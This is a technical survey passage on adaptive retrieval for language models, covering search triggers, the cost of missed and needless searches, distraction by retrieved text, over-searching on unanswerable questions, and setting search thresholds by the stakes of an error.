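Maximum entropy, which depends on the model's confidence, had the best score on all three datasets, though its lead was never more than ten questions out of 500. Comparing each trigger with random choice at the same search rate is more informative. Entropy beat random choice by about 2 points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Question type and popularity each beat it by about half a point on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, question type gained about 1 point and popularity gained nothing. Both did slightly worse than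 random choice on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Marina and colleagues report that their features work better than the model's confidence on complex questions. The evidence comes mainly from MuSiQue, where combining all the features gave 12.2%, compared with 10.6% for a combination of uncertainty measures, a difference of eight questions. The combination of all features also includes the relevance of the retrieved documents, which can be measured only after searching, so the system searched on every question and saved no searches.

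Using question features saves computation. The system can start searching without waiting for a draft answer, and it needs no token probabilities. On Natural Questions, popularity and question type used about a third less computation than maximum entropy, while SeaKR used 19 times as much as those two features. This approach still depends partly on the model, because the classifier learns from questions that one particular model got right or wrong. An operator who changes models should therefore retrain it.

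Triggers based on the question's text can also be sensitive to its wording. In *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, Bansal and Agarwal (2026) trained classifiers to sort 7,727 questions into factual, reasoning and summarization requests. Simple keyword features scored 3.1 F1 points higher than a representation of the question's meaning. A classifier that depends on keywords may change its decision when a user rephrases the question. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in wording that preserved the meaning greatly altered adaptive systems' search decisions and accuracy. Larger models answered more questions correctly but were not correspondingly more robust to rewording.

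## What is lost when the trigger misfires

A confidence trigger misses the false claims that the model generated with the most confidence, so the reader probably gets no warning from the wording either. A needless retrieval takes time and costs money, and the retrieved text sometimes turns a true claim into a false one.

### An answer with 20 claims

Take an invented long answer with 20 claims, 4 of them false. The trigger flags 60% of the false claims and 25% of the true ones, and the system runs one search for each flagged claim. A search corrects 70% of the flagged false claims and corrupts 5% of the flagged true ones. On average, this gives:

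| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Flagged, so the system searches | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Not flagged | 1.6 | 12 | 13.6 |
| Changed by a search | 1.68 corrected | 0.2 corrupted | 1.88 |

The finished answer contains 4 − 1.68 + 0.2 = 2.52 false claims. Of these, 1.6 never triggered a search, 0.72 triggered a search but were not corrected, and 0.2 are new. Only about a quarter of the 6.4 searches improved the answer.

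If the flags are independent, the chance that the trigger caught all four false claims is 0.6⁴, or 13%. The chance that the finished answer contains no false claims is only about 2.5%, because every flagged error also needs a successful search and no search may introduce an error into a true claim. The flags are probably not independent, though, since related errors tend to occur together, as Lin and colleagues found in agent runs. In the extreme case, the trigger flags all four false claims 60% of the time and none of them 40% of the time. The average number of remaining errors is 2.52 whether or not the flags are independent.

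Searching for all 20 claims would leave 2.0 false claims. The 13.6 extra searches would correct 1.12 errors but introduce 0.6, a net reduction of about half an error. If searches corrupted more than 9.3% of true claims instead of 5%, searching for every claim would leave more errors than the trigger does.

### When a search fails to correct an error

A 70% correction rate may be optimistic, especially if the false claim is still in the text when the documents arrive. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this with four open models. They collected wrong answers that each model had given without documents, put each one back into the conversation as an earlier reply, and supplied passages containing the right answer. A confident earlier answer lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, by 16.1 points compared with the same passages alone.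 When a user insisted on the wrong answer instead, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b.

This is a particular risk with DRAGIN and REALM-Retrieve. Unlike FLARE, they do not rewrite the doubtful sentence from the start, so the model may have to contradict what it has just written.

Giving the model more documents did not solve the problem. In a separate test with search agents, Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20. The share of answer-containing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Even when its prompt contained a decisive passage from the start, Nemotron used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs.

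Facts that have changed since a model's training are a likely source of missed retrievals, because the model is unlikely to be uncertain about something that was true in its training text. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, including 62 from US drug labels. Letting models search raised their accuracy in checking claims about these facts by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model. A system whose trigger never fired on such claims would get none of that gain.

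Some answers were still outdated even when the model searched. Five months after Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as head of PayPal, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, confirmed that Chriss held the job. It had searched but relied on the short previews in the results and opened no page. Across seven model setups, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could explain some of this difference, but a controlled test found a similar pattern. On 50 claims about sport, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when Walters and colleagues put the page in its prompt.

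### What a reader can infer from a partly checked answer

In the 20-claim example, about 14% of the claims that the system searched for are still false after the search (0.92 of 6.4), compared with 12% of the unflagged claims (1.6 of 13.6). This is because the trigger selected the more doubtful claims, and searching did not correct all the errors in them. A reader who sees sources beside only those claims would probably assume they are more reliable than the rest.

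If the checks find nothing wrong, the reader can trust the whole answer somewhat more, but how much more depends on its length. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate this with Bayes' rule. Let p be the prior probability that an answer has no false claims, and q the probability that an answer with false claims passes the check. The probability that an answer that passed has no false claims is then

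p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If a flawed answer contains two false claims and a perfect checker examines five of its claims at random, the answer has a 22% chance of passing if it has 10 claims and an 88% chance if it has 80. If an answer has a 50% chance of being flawless before the check, passing raises that chance to 82% for the 10-claim answer but only to 53% for the 80-claim one.

Checking the claims a trigger flags usually works better than checking claims at random. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being flawless and otherwise contains one false claim among 20. Six random checks would miss the false claim 70% of the time, so passing them raises the probability that the answer is flawless only to 59%. A trigger that flags 60% of false claims would miss it 40% of the time, which raises the probability to 71%. But if the likely error is one the model would state confidently, a bad answer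 will almost always pass, and passing is almost no evidence that the answer is flawless.

Readers do not follow Bayes' rule very closely when deciding how much to trust an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Highlighting can also mislead readers. In a user test in *HoT* (2025), readers who saw answers with the supporting facts highlighted accurately judged 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones.

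Warnings on some claims can also make the unmarked ones look safer. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans a mixture of true and false news headlines. The group that saw a "disputed" warning on half of the false headlines rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than a control group did. In a second experiment, which asked people what they would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because the unmarked ones no longer looked as if someone had checked them. Nobody appears to have repeated this with partly checked AI answers, but the same inference would be dangerous there, because the unmarked claims include the model's confident errors. Labeling the unmarked claims "not checked" would be a simple precaution.

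*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested the effect of displaying uncertainty more directly. It gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with an AI answer to each, half of them wrong. Highlighting the improbable words in the answer raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing an uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning reduced the use of the links provided from 56% to 32%, and web searches from 34% to 25%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant difference. Showing people the signal that FLARE uses therefore did not help them catch the errors that a trigger would miss.

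Telling readers what to check may work better than showing them plain confidence cues. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that groups doubtful passages, ranks them and suggests what to do about each. In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount, it made verification more efficient than plain cues did. However, if the ranking is based on the model's confidence, confident errors will be near the bottom.

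### Delay, cost and distraction

Needless searches are easier to notice than missed ones because they add to the bill and the waiting time. In the 20-claim example, four of the 6.4 searches are for claims that were already true. If each search and rewrite takes two seconds, they delay the answer by about 13 seconds, eight of them spent on true claims. Running the searches in parallel would shorten the wait, but a system that searches while writing often can't, because each sentence depends on the one before it.

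Retrieved text can also make an answer worse. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by asking the model to answer from that passage or decline if the answer isn't there:

distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines)

They then paired a passage containing the right answer with an irrelevant one and tested seven models, mostly from 2024, on Natural Questions. Adding a highly distracting passage (a score above 0.8) lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, and adding a weakly distracting one (below 0.2) lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, but Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, which the distracting passage had described as a common mistaken belief.

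A better retriever does not necessarily reduce this danger. The irrelevant passages returned by stronger retrieval systems were more distracting, presumably because a passage has to look relevant for these systems to return it. Training the language model helped more. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on highly distracting passages, and its accuracy on a mixed test from Natural Questions rose from 40.3% to 49.4%, compared with 46.9% after training on ordinary search results.

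Distraction is much weaker in some current models. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested questions about long documents, giving each model either only the pages it needed or the top three search results. When the results included every needed page, the extra pages lowered the scores of the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra by only 1.9 to 4.2 points. When a needed page was missing, their scores fell by 35 to 39 points. Two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost 19.9 and 25.9 points even with every needed page present, mostly because they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. For an operator with an up-to-date model, searches that miss the evidence are therefore probably a bigger problem than searches that add irrelevant text.

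Specialist subjects bring a harder kind of distraction, in which the retrieved text is on topic but does not settle the question. In the tax-law test in *GT-FENG* (2026), 11 models received the current version of articles when a different version applied to the question. About 60% of their wrong answers gave an amount found in the current version but not in the applicable one. On biomedical questions from *CLADE* (2026) about what a drug treats, Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly 26.0% of the time when the page named only the broader category of the answer, and 2.2% of the time when the page contained nothing about what the drug treats. Some of this gap comes from the questions themselves, because small models also made more errors on the first group of questions when given no page.

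Expert reviewers in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found a similar loss. They judged 68.0% of GPT-4o's responses factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it, although accuracy per statement fell by only 1.6 points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would use the same documents.

Retrieval can lower accuracy through the prompt's instructions as well as through distraction. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model scored 83.7% without documents, about six points higher than with clean search results. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents but "Not enough information" with them, because the prompt had instructed it to answer only from the documents. Changing that instruction would probably recover most of these lost answers without a trigger.

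Filtering the retrieved documents before the model answers also reduces the harm. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that selects documents based on relevance assessments. When the distractors came from other questions, this raised the share of useful documents from under half to about three quarters. Passages written to assert a plausible wrong answer were harder to filter out, but answers still improved. One relevance judgment was enough, so the extra computation is modest.

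### Questions that have no answer

Searching is most obviously wasteful when the question has no definite answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, first version January 2026) studies this problem using 1,188 questions, half answerable and half unanswerable, matched for length and subject. Some unanswerable questions concern the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

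They tested nine models without search and with up to ten searches per question. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined, expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answer accuracy, no search | Answer accuracy, with search | Correct abstention, no search | Correct abstention, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
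| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 | 71.7 | 53.5 | 47.6 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7 | 72.1 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2 | 72.8 | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 71.3 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 53.2 |
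| Reported average | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 |

On average, search raised answer accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered correct abstention by 7.0. The accuracy gain was consistent across models, but much of the drop in abstention came from Hermes3-3B, a very small model whose score fell by 33.3 points. Excluding that model, average abstention fell only from 52.7 to 50.2, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The nine abstention scores without search average 53.6, not the reported 54.7.) The evidence that search makes large models answer unanswerable questions is therefore fairly weak. A bigger problem is that the models fail to abstain on about half of these questions even without search.

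To measure cost, Xie and colleagues introduced tokens per correctness (TPC), which divides the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. The cost of one response is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

A response with 300 tokens written, 2,000 read and one search has a total of 300 + 500 + 500 = 1,300. If half of such responses are correct, TPC is 2,600. In the main test, search doubled average TPC from 382 to 765. For most models, attempts to answer unanswerable questions had the highest total of any outcome.

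The weight on searches, 500 written tokens each, looks too low. The paper bases it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million written tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 written tokens. Needless searches would be much more expensive than TPC indicates for an operator who pays a search service. They could be cheaper for an operator who runs a local index.

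When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, TPC rose from 517 to 1,492 with little benefit. Answer accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, while correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. A deep research version of the same model, built for long investigations, reached a TPC of 38,900.

They also varied how many searches o4-mini could make. Accuracy over both kinds of question was 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with one, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to 19, while TPC rose from 722 to 9,120. These TPC values do not match the main test, where the same model had a TPC of about 1,020 with up to ten searches, so the setup must have differed, perhaps by pushing the model to use its full allowance. The leveling off in accuracy after three searches is more informative than the exact TPC values.

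Noisy sources led to more searching. For six models, replacing a current copy of Wikipedia with a general web collection that excluded Wikipedia raised TPC from 733 to 2,607, while answer accuracy fell by only 1.3 points and abstention stayed the same. Live web search gave the best answer accuracy, 72.3%, and the worst abstention, 46.5%. Abstention was closely linked to what the search returned. Models abstained on 89% to 99% of questions when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when every one seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up just 13% to 22% of the results, because people seldom write about what is unknown.

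GPT-4o-mini also abstained less often on the final question of a conversation when all the preceding questions, up to eight, had been answerable. After a run of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly. TPC grew with conversation length in both cases.

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies on the same six models, none of which required training:

| Remedy | Answer accuracy | Correct abstention | TPC |
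|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Show examples of abstention | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Add documents stating that there is no answer | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

Showing examples worked best, but it lowered answer accuracy by 1.8 points, and the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Half of these test questions have no answer, which is surely a larger share than most systems receive. If fewer than about 12% of a system's questions are unanswerable, the same prompt would lower its overall accuracy (1.8 × 0.88 ≈ 13.2 × 0.12), although it could still be worthwhile if a false answer does more harm than a refusal.

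### Setting the threshold by the stakes

A wrong release date for a film may do a reader no harm, while a wrong dose could injure someone. Xie and colleagues similarly argue that a system should stop searching early in a casual conversation but can be justified in searching much more for a medical diagnosis. If the general rule is to search when the expected benefit outweighs the effort, the threshold for searching depends on how much harm an error could do.

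Let p be the probability that a claim is false, L the harm a false claim does and c the cost of a search. Let r be the chance that a search corrects a false claim, and k the chance that it corrupts a true one. A search is worthwhile when

L × (rp − k(1 − p)) > c

which rearranges to

p > (c/L + k) / (r + k)

With r = 0.7 and k = 0.05, as in the 20-claim example, the thresholds are:

| Harm of a false claim, in units of one search | Search if the chance of error is above | Search if calibrated confidence is below |
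|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 0.93 |

As the stakes rise, the confidence threshold rises quickly at first and then levels off. Even if searching took no time or compute, a claim with less than a 6.7% chance of being false would be better left unchecked, because a search would be more likely to corrupt it than correct it. If the model were less distracted by retrieved documents and corrupted only 1% of true claims, that limit would drop to 1.4%, which would strengthen the case for searching almost every time.

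The choice is simpler for an operator who knows only whether the trigger flagged a claim. In the 20-claim example, removing one false claim takes 4.3 searches in the flagged group and about 26 in the rest. If removing a false claim is worth fewer than 4.3 searches, the system should not search at all. If it is worth between 4.3 and 26, the system should search only for flagged claims, and if it is worth more than 26, the system should search for every claim.

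The main argument for always searching is that models can be confidently wrong. The table is based on the assumption that the operator can convert confidence into a true probability of error, but a model may have a confidence of 0.98 in a falsehood it has learned. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 adds searches but still doesn't trigger one for that falsehood. When errors are serious and a current model is good at ignoring irrelevant text, searching for every factual claim is the safer default. Selective search makes more sense when errors are minor, searches are slow or expensive, or the documents are poor enough to do harm. A system could also always search for doses, legal deadlines and sums of money, but search for background details only when confidence is low.

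However, a system that always searches can still give unsupported answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search service that summarizes Reddit comments. Two automatic checkers agreed that 8.7% of the claims had no support in the evidence the service had gathered, and at least one checker rejected 31.1%.

The operator also has to decide whether to show the answer. If a reliable answer is worth V and an unreliable one does harm L, Bańka and Chudziak's rule is to accept it only when the probability that it is reliable is at least L/(V + L), which is 90% if the harm is nine times the value. Under their assumptions of perfect checking, an even prior and two false claims in each bad answer, reaching 90% takes 7 random checks for a 10-claim answer and 53 for an 80-claim one. Real searches are less reliable. In the 20-claim example, searching for every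 claim leaves only an 11% chance that the answer is free of errors. Where a single false claim is unacceptable, no threshold is high enough, and the operator needs a shorter answer or a person to check it.
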